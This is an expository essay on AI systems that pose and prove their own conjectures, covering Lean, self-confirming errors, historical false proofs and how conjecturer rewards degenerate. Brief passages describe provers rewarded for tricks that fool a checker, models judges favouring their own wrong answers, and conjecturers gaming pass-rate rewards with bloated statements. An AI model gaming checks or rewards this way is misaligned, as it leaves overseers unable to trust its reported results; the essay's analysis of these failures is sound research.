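# Catching errors when AI systems pose and prove their own conjectures

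## How an AI system can pose, prove and accept its own theorems

Automated mathematical discovery is the use of computer programs to find new mathematics. It involves posing statements and proving them, but early programs often only posed them. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, from the 1970s, arrived at known facts such as the unique factorisation of whole numbers into primes, but it did not try to prove its conjectures (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024). Newer systems, most of them built on large language models, do both. Some also learn from the results they have accepted, or use them to prove more. The criteria in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) for a machine that discovers mathematics by itself include running in a closed loop, adding its discoveries to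 its own knowledge, and continuing to find new ones.

A closed loop is hard to trust if the system that writes a proof also decides whether the proof is good or what the theorem means, because the process that made a mistake may also fail to catch it.

Much of the recent progress avoids part of this problem because people chose the questions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that settled 9 of 353 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a test built from 68 such problems, of which a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two on a budget of $300 each. The test measures only how well a system solves problems it is given. Anyone can compare a machine's theorem with the question Erdős asked, but when the machine poses the question itself, nobody has fixed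 beforehand what the question means.

### Once round the loop

The conjecturer is the model that proposes new statements, and the prover is the model that tries to prove them. One model can fill both roles. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025) built a loop simple enough to follow by hand, using OpenAI's model o3 for both.

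A person starts the loop with a library, which at first is a short file of definitions. In the experiment, the file defined three little-studied kinds of set from topology, which the researchers named P1, P2 and P3 so that the model could not rely on what it had read about them. The conjecturer reads the library and writes statements about these sets, with instructions that they need not be true. Lean, a program that checks proofs, rejects any statement that is badly formed or follows at once from a theorem already in the library. The prover then gets up to 16 attempts at each remaining statement. Lean checks each attempt, and if it fails, the prover receives the error message before trying again. Once Lean accepts a proof, the theorem and its proof join the library used in the next round.

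Kasaura and colleagues separated posing from proving because a model that writes a statement and its proof in one go favours easy theorems. It produces a theorem $T$ with probability proportional to $s(T)\,r(T)$, where $s(T)$ is the chance that the model writes the statement and $r(T)$ is its pass rate, the share of its proof attempts that succeed. With $N$ independent tries per statement, the second factor becomes $1-(1-r(T))^N$, so for a theorem with a pass rate of 5%, 16 tries raise the chance of a proof from 5% to about 56%. The experimental results fitted this. Over 20 runs, the one-go method averaged 328 theorems per run but never found the one the researchers were hoping for, that the overlap of two P2 sets is again a P2 set. The loop averaged only 106 theorems but found that theorem in five of its 20 runs.

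The growing library helped too. When the researchers had the model prove all 2,123 of the loop's theorems again, it proved 99% when it could see the earlier library and 91% with only the definitions. But if a false result were accepted, reuse would also carry it into later proofs.

Other loops train on the results they accept. In *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), proofs that pass the checker become training data for the prover. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) adds a third role, a guide, to the usual two.

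Loops also differ in how they accept theorems. In *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, Ota, Osa and Harada (2026) at first gave their agent only three axioms of logic and one rule of inference. Anything the agent can derive by legal moves is a theorem, so no separate judgment is needed to accept it. After each generation of search, they pick out general theorems that the agent cannot reliably prove again and turn each into a single new move. The agent found tens of thousands of theorems this way.

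At the other extreme, a language model judges the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a team of agents that write their proofs in English. A person sets the overall problem, and the agents pose intermediate claims as they work on it. A separate copy of a model referees each claim, and those it passes enter a shared network of facts that every agent may use. One run lasted about five days and added 3,157 facts to the network. Liu calls these facts "verified", but this has little in common with verification in Lean, which checks formal proofs mechanically.

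### Written proofs and formal proofs

A proof shows that a statement follows from things already granted. An error can occur in the proof of a true statement, or in the statement itself, so that a flawless proof establishes something nobody meant to claim.

Mathematicians publish proofs in prose, omitting steps they expect a trained reader to fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) gives a definition of formal proof that goes back to David Hilbert: a list of statements in which each statement $B$ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in that form.

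It is easy to see why. Ota and colleagues use a system of this kind, and in it even "$A$ implies $A$" takes five lines. Two of the axioms are enough:

- Axiom 1: $X \to (Y \to X)$
- Axiom 2: $(X \to (Y \to Z)) \to ((X \to Y) \to (X \to Z))$

The letters $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ may stand for any statements at all. The proof runs:

1. $A \to ((A \to A) \to A)$, by axiom 1.
2. $(A \to ((A \to A) \to A)) \to ((A \to (A \to A)) \to (A \to A))$, by axiom 2.
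3. $(A \to (A \to A)) \to (A \to A)$, from lines 1 and 2.
4. $A \to (A \to A)$, by axiom 1.
5. $A \to A$, from lines 4 and 3.

Finding this list takes some ingenuity, but a short program can check it by testing whether each line matches a pattern.

A proof assistant makes this style of proof practical. It is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language, and Lean is the one that mathematicians use most. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

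```lean
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The part before `:=` names the theorem and states formally that for every natural number $n$ there is some $k$ with $n + n = 2k$. The part after it is the proof. It sets $k = n$ and then uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, to prove the remaining equation, $n + n = 2n$.

`omega` is a large program and may have bugs, but Lean's users do not have to trust it. It must produce a full proof in Lean's basic language, which a much smaller program, the kernel, then checks step by step. The kernel checks a language model's proofs in the same way, so in *AutoGraphForge* (Pastorek, 2026), "the model only proposes and the kernel disposes". If someone changes `2 * k` to `2 * k + 1`, the theorem becomes false, `omega` fails, and no other second line will pass the kernel's check unless the kernel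 has a fault or someone has added a bad assumption.

Users rarely start from bare axioms. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof may cite (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). AI can now write much longer proofs in much less time than people once needed. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can pack, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that its AI had written in 11 days. Liu notes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude found in November consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note.

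Nobody is going to read 17 million lines, and checking the proof doesn't require it, but someone still has to read the statement being proved. Lean's reference manual warns that the software can establish that a statement has been proved, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

### "Sorry", and what an axiom is

In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. When `sorry` follows the `:=`, Lean checks that the statement makes sense, gives a warning, and continues as if the proof were there. People use it to sketch a long argument before filling in the parts. It is also convenient for writing down conjectures, and Kasaura and colleagues told their conjecturer to end every statement with it.

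Leo de Moura, who created Lean, shows another use in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*. One party writes a file of theorems ending in `sorry`, another supplies the proofs, and a tool called Comparator checks that the statements have not changed. In his example, the solver must supply a number called `large` and a proof that 37 is less than `large`, and picks 38.

`sorry` uses an axiom, a statement that Lean takes as given without proof, and this axiom can be used to prove anything. Ordinary mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, but users can declare more, which is risky. Lean's *Axioms* chapter has a two-line file that declares a falsehood as an axiom and then derives $2 = 5$ from it. The kernel accepts this because it checks that conclusions follow from the axioms, but cannot check whether a new axiom is true or even consistent with the others.

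In everyday use, Lean's editor puts a check mark beside each theorem whose proof the kernel has accepted, even if the theorem depends on an earlier lemma that ends in `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. A loop that reuses its own results but checks only the newest proof could fill its library with theorems that depend on a lemma left unproved several rounds earlier.

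The manual groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with proofs by someone trying to cheat, and recommends the strictest checks for both. That seems right for any prover trained only on whether its proofs are accepted, since such training rewards a trick that fools the checker as much as it rewards a valid proof.

### Errors that confirm themselves

Most mistakes in mathematics are ordinary ones, such as a dropped minus sign, which the next reader notices because they have no reason to drop the same sign. In a self-confirming error, whatever caused the mistake also affects the check, so the loop accepts the mistake and later rounds reinforce it.

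In an invented example, the loop works in English with no proof assistant, and the model has learned Lagrange's theorem backwards. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a solid. Lagrange's theorem is that the size of any subgroup of a finite group divides the size of the whole group. The model has instead learned that a finite group has a subgroup of every size that divides its own. It conjectures that every group with 12 elements has a subgroup with 6. Its one-line proof is that 6 divides 12, so Lagrange's theorem gives the subgroup. A fresh copy of the model, which has learned the same false version, then referees the proof. It confirms that 6 divides 12 and that the theorem applies, so it accepts the result.

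The result is false, because the 12 rotations of a regular tetrahedron form a group that has no subgroup with 6 elements. But the next round can now cite the result as a lemma, and if the system trains on its accepted proofs, it becomes slightly more likely to use the converse of Lagrange's theorem again.

If the prover had written that 12 divided by 6 is 3, the referee would very probably have caught it. Telling the referee to take more care, or running it ten times, does little to catch the false converse of Lagrange's theorem. Two checks that don't depend on what the model has learned about Lagrange would stop this error. A proof assistant would reject the converse because it has no proof, and a few lines of code could show that it is false by listing the subgroups of the tetrahedron's rotations.

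Suppose 10 proofs in 100 are wrong and a referee catches nine errors in ten. If the referee's errors are unrelated to the prover's, it misses about one wrong proof, and a second referee of the same quality reduces that to 0.1 on average. But if five of the ten wrong proofs rest on lemmas that the referee has also learned wrongly, the referee and every copy of it will miss those five.

There is evidence that models tend to miss their own errors when they act as judges, though the cleanest evidence comes from outside mathematics. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, without being told which model had produced them. After the researchers controlled for how lax each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to miss, a judge still had higher odds of accepting a wrong answer if it had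 produced that answer itself. In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct, no matter which model had written it. Using a stricter judge would fix that kind of laxity, but a stricter judge with the same false belief about Lagrange's theorem would still accept the proof.

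Bugs in ordinary code, as well as language models, can cause errors. Pastorek's AutoGraphForge proposes inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are networks of points and links, and then looks for counterexamples among about 348,000 graphs. A bug in the code that computes one of those properties could distort both the data that suggest an inequality and the data that test it. To check for this, Pastorek compared the code's output with independently computed values on 2,500 graphs and found no mismatches.

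Errors can enter the loop at several points. The conjecturer may choose trivial or pointless statements. The prover may take a false step, a model acting as judge may accept it, and later rounds may build on the result. The proof assistant may have a fault, or the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Finally, the people who read the theorem may misunderstand it, or may have to decide whether to rely on a proof that none of them understands.

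## False proofs that mathematicians accepted, and how they were found

Human mathematicians also build on accepted results, and some of those results had false proofs. Several cases are documented well enough to show which step was wrong, who missed the error and how it was found.

### Kempe's double swap

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe, an English barrister, published a proof in 1879. He supposed that some maps need five colours and took one with as few countries as possible. Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. Removing such a country, U, leaves a smaller map that can be coloured with four colours. If U's neighbours use only three of them, U can have the fourth.

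Suppose instead that U has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. The red–green chain from the red neighbour contains every country that can be reached from it through only red and green countries. Swapping red and green in this chain gives another valid colouring. If the chain does not reach the green neighbour, the swap turns the red neighbour green and frees red for U. If it does, the chain and U form a ring that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. The blue–yellow chain from the blue neighbour then cannot reach the yellow neighbour, and swapping its colours frees blue for U, so this part of the proof is correct.

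With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. Say the colours around U are red, blue, green, yellow and blue. In the hard case, a red–green chain joins the red neighbour to the green one, and a red–yellow chain joins it to the yellow one. Kempe freed blue with two swaps:

1. He swapped blue and yellow in the chain of the first blue neighbour, which the red–green ring keeps away from the yellow neighbour.
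2. He swapped blue and green in the chain of the second blue neighbour, which the red–yellow ring keeps away from the green neighbour.

Either swap is valid alone. But the two rings can cross at a red country, and then a yellow country in the first chain may border a green country in the second. Making both swaps turns both countries blue. Slides on the website Theorem of the Day attribute the error to the repeated colour, since both chains contain blue, whereas with four neighbours the two chains have no colour in common.

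Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map in 1890 on which the double swap fails. Four colours are enough for that map, so he had refuted a step in the proof but not the theorem. He also used part of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough.

Kempe's proof brought him great acclaim for eleven years, according to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, a history from the University of St Andrews. The physicist P. G. Tait followed it with two papers, which contained "a number of basic errors". *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) notes that nobody disputed the gap once Heawood had shown it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer to check a huge number of cases, and Georges Gonthier later checked a proof of it in a proof assistant.

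### Grunwald's theorem and the prime 2

Kempe's was a single proof. In 1948 a theorem with two published proofs turned out to be false.

Number theorists often study a problem one prime at a time and then try to combine the answers. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a theorem about doing this for cyclic extensions, which are enlargements of a number system with an especially simple symmetry. He claimed that, for any choice of behaviour at a finite set of primes, a cyclic extension of a suitable degree $n$ with that behaviour exists. One easily tested consequence is that a number should be an $n$th power if it is an $n$th power modulo every power of $p$ for all but finitely many primes $p$.

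Shianghao Wang's counterexample was the number 16, with $n = 8$. It rests on a factorisation:

$$x^8 - 16 = (x^2-2)(x^2+2)\big((x-1)^2+1\big)\big((x+1)^2+1\big)$$

For an odd prime $p$, one can make the right-hand side divisible by $p$ if 2, −2 or −1 is a square modulo $p$. At least one of them always is. If neither −1 nor 2 is a square, then their product −2 is, because the product of two non-squares modulo $p$ is a square. So 16 is an eighth power modulo every odd prime. For instance, $3^8$ and 16 both leave remainder 2 when divided by 7. 16 is also an eighth power modulo every power of an odd prime. Yet it is not the eighth power of any rational number, since its positive eighth root is $\sqrt{2}$.

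The mistake was in a lemma about a prime $p$, which Grunwald had taken from his 1932 thesis. As Roquette (2005) explains in *The Brauer-Hasse-Noether theorem*, Grunwald did not see that $p = 2$ needs special care. Modulo a power of an odd prime, the powers of some number run through every remainder that the prime does not divide. Modulo 8 no number does this, because 1, 3, 5 and 7 all square to 1. The theorem can fail only when $n$ is divisible by 8.

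In 1942 George Whaples published a simpler proof that avoided the analytic number theory Grunwald had used, but he overlooked the same special case. In the spring of 1948 a student presented Whaples' proof in Emil Artin's seminar at Princeton. Some days later Wang came to Artin's office with a counterexample to a lemma in the proof, and within another hour or two he had a counterexample to the theorem itself. John Tate, then a student in the seminar, recalled in a letter to Roquette that they had all heard the proof "without our noticing anything".

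The error also threatened a more important result. In 1932 Richard Brauer, Helmut Hasse and Emmy Noether had published what they called their Main Theorem, on the structure of a large class of algebras. One step needed an existence theorem that they did not prove. They referred readers to a footnote in another paper by Hasse, where he only promised a proof elsewhere. Hasse, who had supervised Grunwald's thesis, later cited Grunwald's theorem to fill the gap. After Wang's discovery, Hasse showed that the Main Theorem needs only a weaker statement, which holds in every case. He and Wang each worked out exactly when Grunwald's theorem fails, and mathematicians now use the corrected version, the Grunwald–Wang theorem.

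### The Italian school

Two earlier proofs had similarly shared an assumption. In the first half of the twentieth century, an Italian school of geometers led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi built a theory of algebraic surfaces (surfaces defined by polynomial equations), relying heavily on geometric intuition. The theory's Fundamental Theorem gives the dimension of a space attached to each surface. Enriques published a proof in 1904, and he later said that everyone accepted it at first. Severi published another in 1905. In 1921 Severi pointed out that both proofs relied on an assumption that nobody had proved in full generality.

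Enriques counted the curves "infinitely close" to a given curve on the surface and assumed that they belonged to a continuous family of actual curves, but they need not. For a simpler example of the problem, take the parabola $y = x^2$ and the line $y = 0$, which touch at the origin. When $x$ is tiny, $x^2$ is negligible, so to a first approximation a point can move away from the origin and stay on both curves. But the curves have no other point in common. Enriques gave a similar example in 1936, with surfaces that touch along a curve, in a paper that Mumford (2011) translates in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*.

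Henri Poincaré had proved the theorem in 1910 using analysis, so it was not in doubt, but the Italians wanted a geometric proof. De Toffoli and Fontanari list three more failed attempts, one by Beniamino Segre in 1938 and one each by Enriques and Severi in 1942. In a 1945 letter, Enriques admitted that his latest proof was wrong and said that discovering this had also exposed the error in Severi's. He still thought an earlier argument of his was "substantially right". Mumford agrees that it was nearly complete, though it needed definitions that came only with Alexander Grothendieck's work decades later. Enriques had called the argument "fully rigorous", but Castelnuovo, who edited his posthumous book, warned readers that it had many gaps.

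Some of the school's other results were false. In 1934 Severi claimed that a certain space attached to any algebraic surface is finite-dimensional, but David Mumford showed in 1968 that for many surfaces it is not. In 1946 Severi claimed to prove that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, which are points where it pinches like the tip of a double cone. The Barth sextic, a surface of degree six, has 65. According to the Wikipedia article *Italian school of algebraic geometry*, Severi did not accept that his arguments were inadequate, and bitter disputes followed. Few people had the standing to overrule him. His obituary, *Francesco Severi* (1963), says that "nearly everybody has been to school with Severi".

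### Hilbert's twenty-first problem

A false answer to one of David Hilbert's famous problems lasted much longer. The problem concerns systems of differential equations $y' = A(z)\,y$, where $y$ is a column of $n$ unknown functions of a complex variable $z$, and $A(z)$ is an $n \times n$ matrix whose entries become infinite at a few singular points. A solution may change when followed once around a singular point, and a matrix called the monodromy describes the change. Hilbert asked whether every choice of singular points and consistent monodromy matrices comes from a Fuchsian system, meaning one where $A(z)$ grows no faster than $1/(z-a)$ near each singular point $a$.

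Josip Plemelj answered yes to Hilbert's 21st problem in 1908. His solution was considered final for almost 75 years, according to Hladnik's *Professor Plemelj and solving Hilbert's 21st problem*.

Plemelj first found a system with the right monodromy that was regular, which means that its solutions grow no faster than some power of $1/(z-a)$ near each singular point. Every Fuchsian system is regular, but not every regular system is Fuchsian. Take the system

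$$y_1' = \frac{y_2}{z^2}, \qquad y_2' = 0.$$

Its solutions are $y_2 = c$ and $y_1 = d - c/z$, which grow only like $1/z$. But the coefficient grows like $1/z^2$, so the system is not Fuchsian. Substituting $u = z\,y_1$ fixes this by turning the first equation into $u' = (u + y_2)/z$, but it also creates a new singular point at infinity.

Plemelj had to make repairs of this kind at all the singular points without spoiling any of them. His method works if at least one of the monodromy matrices can be diagonalized, but he overlooked that sometimes none of them can.

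Doubts about the proof arose in the early 1980s, but mathematicians did not at first consider them serious. Andrei Bolibrukh then found a counterexample in 1988 and published it in 1989 (Gontsov and Poberezhnyi 2008, *Various versions of the Riemann–Hilbert problem for linear differential equations*). He exhibited monodromy that a regular system can have but no Fuchsian system can. Wil Dekkers had shown in 1978 that Plemelj's claim holds for $n = 2$, and the counterexamples begin at $n = 3$ (Wikipedia, *Hilbert's twenty-first problem*). Bolibrukh also found conditions under which the claim holds for larger systems (Ilyashenko 2004, *Three gems in the theory of linear differential equations*).

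### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in a lecture, *Univalent Foundations* (2014). These errors were part of why he turned to proof assistants.

Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published one such proof in a journal in 1991 (Voevodsky's lecture gives the date as 1989). It dealt with homotopy types, the shapes of spaces when one ignores stretching and bending. Grothendieck had proposed to describe them by ∞-groupoids, which consist of points, paths between points, paths between those paths, and so on. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that strict ∞-groupoids are enough, meaning those in which rules such as $(ab)c = a(bc)$ hold exactly, whereas weak ones only require a higher path connecting the two sides.

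In 1998 Carlos Simpson contradicted them. Simpson's *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids* shows that strict groupoids cannot fully describe even an ordinary sphere. The reason goes back to a short, well-known calculation. Suppose that one can combine things in two ways, $\circ$ and $*$, that some $e$ changes nothing under either, and that the two ways always satisfy

$$(a * b) \circ (c * d) = (a \circ c) * (b \circ d).$$

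Then it follows that

$$a \circ b = (a * e) \circ (e * b) = (a \circ e) * (e \circ b) = a * b,$$
$$a \circ b = (e * a) \circ (b * e) = (e \circ b) * (a \circ e) = b * a.$$

So in a strict groupoid, $a * b$ exactly equals $b * a$ whenever $a$ and $b$ are paths that start and end at a constant path. On a sphere one can also exchange $a$ and $b$, but only by sliding one past the other, and the sliding carries information about the sphere's shape that a strict groupoid cannot represent.

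This was a counterexample to the conclusion of the 1991 paper, but it did not show which line was wrong. Simpson proved only that if two of the paper's propositions are true, its final claim is false. Kock (2005) wrote in *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* that one of the two papers had to contain an error. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013, even though *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) had reached Simpson's conclusion by another argument. He recalled that other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody challenged him and Kapranov on it.

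Finding the faulty line took even longer. Henry (2017) wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* that most people believed Simpson but that the place of the mistake was still unclear. In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, Hadzihasanovic (2020) traced it to a sentence in the proof of the original paper's Lemma 3.4. He gave a counterexample to the claim there that a sequence of elementary moves will turn one diagram into another. He also proved a version of the main result of the original paper's first half, so part of the work survives.

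In most of mathematics, a counterexample quickly leads to the faulty step in a proof. De Toffoli and Fontanari call this convertibility, a term from the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. It means that a proof should contain enough detail for anyone with a counterexample to find the error. They mention Voevodsky's case as an exception. Hadzihasanovic blames the subject's notorious intricacy and the 1991 paper's lack of detail.

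Voevodsky's other error was in "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers", written in 1992–93, which became a foundation for his work on motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research without noticing the error. In 1999–2000 he lectured on the subject at the Institute for Advanced Study, where Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky found only then that a key lemma was false and could not be repaired. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and the corrected argument appeared in 2006. The proof of the earlier paper's main result takes up the last four of 24 chapters in *Lecture Notes on Motivic Cohomology* (Mazza, Voevodsky and Weibel, 2006), the book based on the lectures.

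Voevodsky thought this happened because people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct.

### What exposed the errors

| Faulty proof | How long it stood | What exposed it | What became of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, 1879 | 11 years | A map on which one step fails | True; proved in 1976 |
| Enriques, 1904; Severi, 1905 | 16–17 years | Severi's criticism of an assumption in both | True; Poincaré proved it in 1910 |
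| Plemelj, 1908 | 81 years | A counterexample | True for $n = 2$, false in general |
| Grunwald, 1933; Whaples, 1942 | 15 years | A counterexample | False in special cases; corrected |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky, 1991 | 7 years until Simpson's paper, 22 until Voevodsky accepted it | A counterexample | False |
| Voevodsky, 1992–93 | About 7 years | A line-by-line check | Lemma false; main result true |

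In three of these six cases, the main theorem was true but its proof was wrong. In the other three, a counterexample to the theorem exposed the error. This method can't expose a flawed proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. A program that tried to refute the four-colour theorem by colouring millions of maps would have found no counterexample, and Kempe's proof would have seemed more credible with every map. Some of the AI systems search for counterexamples, which tests the statement but doesn't check the reasoning in the proof.

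A bad proof of a true theorem does little harm in a loop that keeps only the theorem statements. But if the loop also trains on its accepted proofs, the model would learn the double swap and might then use it in a proof whose conclusion is false.

A second proof may add little assurance, as Grunwald's theorem shows. Whaples' proof was some evidence that the analytic part of Grunwald's was sound, but not that the prime 2 had been handled correctly, because Whaples had overlooked the same case. Heinrich Weber's 1886 proof of another basic theorem about extensions of the rational numbers had also gone wrong at the prime 2, and people had failed to notice that error as well. Ten proofs from one AI model may likewise all rest on the same bad lemma.

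A loop in which a language model poses and proves its own conjectures can give the model's results an authority similar to that of a Fields Medalist's work. The agents in Danus rely on refereed claims much as the seminars relied on Voevodsky's lemma. Deligne checked the steps of the lemma's proof anyway, as a proof assistant would have.

### How many published proofs are wrong

Nobody knows how often mathematicians accept false proofs. The famous cases can't be used to estimate a rate, because they are errors that people found in important work. An error in a paper that few people read may never be noticed. De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that since the late nineteenth century, disputes over whether a proof is correct have been rare and usually short, because mathematicians can find the faulty step and agree on it. That seems a fair description of how disputes end, but it is weaker evidence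 about unnoticed errors, which cause no disputes.

AI has made it easier to look for such errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he checked all five himself and found that the mistakes were real. In some cases, there was a counterexample to a theorem as stated.

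One of the five was a 2023 paper of his own, which he had given to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol. The model found that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes certain maps. According to its output, the theorem still seems to hold once the description is corrected. His co-author had independently noticed the same problem a few months earlier.

The five faulty papers that the AI found among the few dozen Castillo-Ramirez checked don't give a reliable error rate, because the AI may have missed others. If he checked 36 papers, say, five would be 14%, but the true share would be 28% if the AI catches half of all faulty papers, and 56% if it catches a quarter. Castillo-Ramirez says he does not know how many mistakes it missed. He also chose the papers by interest rather than at random, and had long wondered about the calculation in his own. A rate would also depend on what one counts, since a wrong constant and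 a false theorem are both mistakes.

All five flags were correct, which is encouraging, but five is a small sample. If only 55% of such flags were correct, all five would still be right about one time in 20. A flag is useful even if we don't know how often flags are correct, because a person can often check it in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper might take weeks.

In a comment on the same post, Michael Rozynski objected that the models learned from a literature that contains errors, so they may miss more errors than one expects. Another reader, Daniel Tan, replied that later training against automated checkers and human verifiers corrects much of this. Both may be right about different errors, because checkers can train a model out of a false step they have caught, but many published mistakes have never been through a checker. Castillo-Ramirez notes that journals rarely print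 corrections and that experts often know of mistakes nobody has written down. A model that learns from published papers may therefore learn the mistake and never see the correction. Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record of reported errors and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them.

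## How the conjecturer is rewarded, and how its problems degenerate

A proof checker such as Lean would have rejected Kempe's double swap, but it does not assess whether a theorem is worth proving. A loop that checks every proof can therefore still produce large numbers of true but useless theorems. Whether it does depends largely on how training rewards the conjecturer.

The conjecturer is usually rewarded for posing statements that the prover can prove in only some of its attempts. The prover has little to learn from a problem it always solves, and if it never solves a problem, there is no proof to train on. As the prover improves, old problems become too easy and the conjecturer has to find harder ones, but there are many ways to make a theorem harder to prove without making it any deeper.

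### Starting from the axioms

Poesia and colleagues built Minimo, a small early system of this kind. It starts with the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory, and a language model of about 8 million parameters. The model's weights are initially random, so it has no prior training on mathematics.

Such a model would normally write gibberish, so a program restricts its choices. At each step, the program lists the symbols that could come next in a well-formed proposition, and the model chooses among those. After "2 + 1 =", for instance, the model could write a number but not a second equals sign. Every finished conjecture is therefore well formed, though it may be false.

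The same model then guides a search for a proof. When the search succeeds, Minimo measures the conjecture's difficulty by how unlikely the proof is under the model. It labels the 10% of conjectures with the least likely proofs "hard", the 50% with the most likely proofs "trivial" and the rest "easy". Minimo trains the model on these labelled statements and prompts it for hard ones in the next round.

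At first the search proves only 10–20% of the conjectures, but Minimo also learns from failed searches. While looking for a proof of the false statement 2 + 1 = 0, it may derive 2 + 1 = 3, which it saves as a true statement with a proof. Without this step, the conjecturer ended up proposing only easy problems. With it, the conjectures became harder over five rounds and the prover improved, even on theorems from a logic textbook it had never trained on.

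However, Poesia and colleagues report that Minimo usually found harder conjectures "by making the statements longer and more complicated" rather than deeper. They put this down to its fixed library. Minimo can't use a theorem it has proved as a lemma, so every proof has to start from the axioms. Deep theorems with short statements tend to have very long proofs from the axioms, which the search can't find.

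### Conjectures that the prover can barely prove

Dong and Ma's system, STP, works in ordinary Lean and starts with a model already trained on a lot of mathematics. It tries to prove the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems that AI translated into Lean, many of them about inequalities.

The standard way to train a prover on such a collection is to let it attempt every statement, train it on the proofs that Lean accepts, and repeat. This stalls once the prover has solved the problems within its reach. Dong and Ma also ran STP with Isabelle, another proof assistant. Once the prover had proved 11.4% of the statements, 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the rest were correct. But it succeeded on at least 47% of STP's own conjectures, which gave it far more proofs to learn from.

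One round of STP goes as follows:

1. The conjecturer receives a theorem that the prover has already proved, the proof, and a lemma used in the proof. It writes a new, related statement.
2. The prover makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each target statement that it has not yet proved.
3. Lean checks the attempts. The prover trains on the correct proofs, except those of statements it can already prove at least half the time.
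4. STP selects conjectures with a pass rate above 0 and at most 1/4, which means between one and eight successes in 32. The proof must also use the lemma from step 1.
5. An "elegancy filter" divides the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of its statement, and drops the fifth of the conjectures with the lowest ratios.
6. STP matches each unproved target statement to the most similar remaining conjecture. The conjecturer then trains on the matched conjectures, with more weight on those that have more matches.

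For example, the conjecturer started from the theorem that $1 + x^2 \le (1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and produced $(1+x)^{2n} \ge 1 + x^n$ for every whole number $n \ge 1$. This is a sensible exercise because it is harder than the original but can be proved by similar methods.

Steps 5 and 6 are needed because the pass rate alone is not a good enough reward. Dong and Ma added step 6 because in early experiments the conjectures soon became mostly algebraic manipulation, even when the starting theorem was about number theory. Step 5 is aimed at long statements with short proofs, and removes the fifth of conjectures with the lowest ratio of proof length to statement length. A 400-character conjecture with a 100-character proof has a ratio of 0.25, whereas a 50-character conjecture with a 300-character proof has a ratio of 6. Because the filter always removes a fifth, four fifths of the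 conjectures would still get through if they all became more bloated together.

Some of the conjectures that Dong and Ma print as examples are rather odd. One is about positive numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that add up to 1, and has two parts:

$$\frac{a}{a^2}+\frac{b}{b^2}+\frac{c}{c^2} \ge \frac34 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{(a+b+c)^2}+\frac{1}{(b+c+a)^2}+\frac{1}{(c+a+b)^2} \ge \frac34.$$

The left-hand side of the first part is always at least 9. Every fraction in the second part equals 1, so that part reduces to the claim that 3 is at least 3/4. In another example, the conjecturer started from a theorem that one number divides another, which means the remainder is always 0, and conjectured that the remainder is at most 1.

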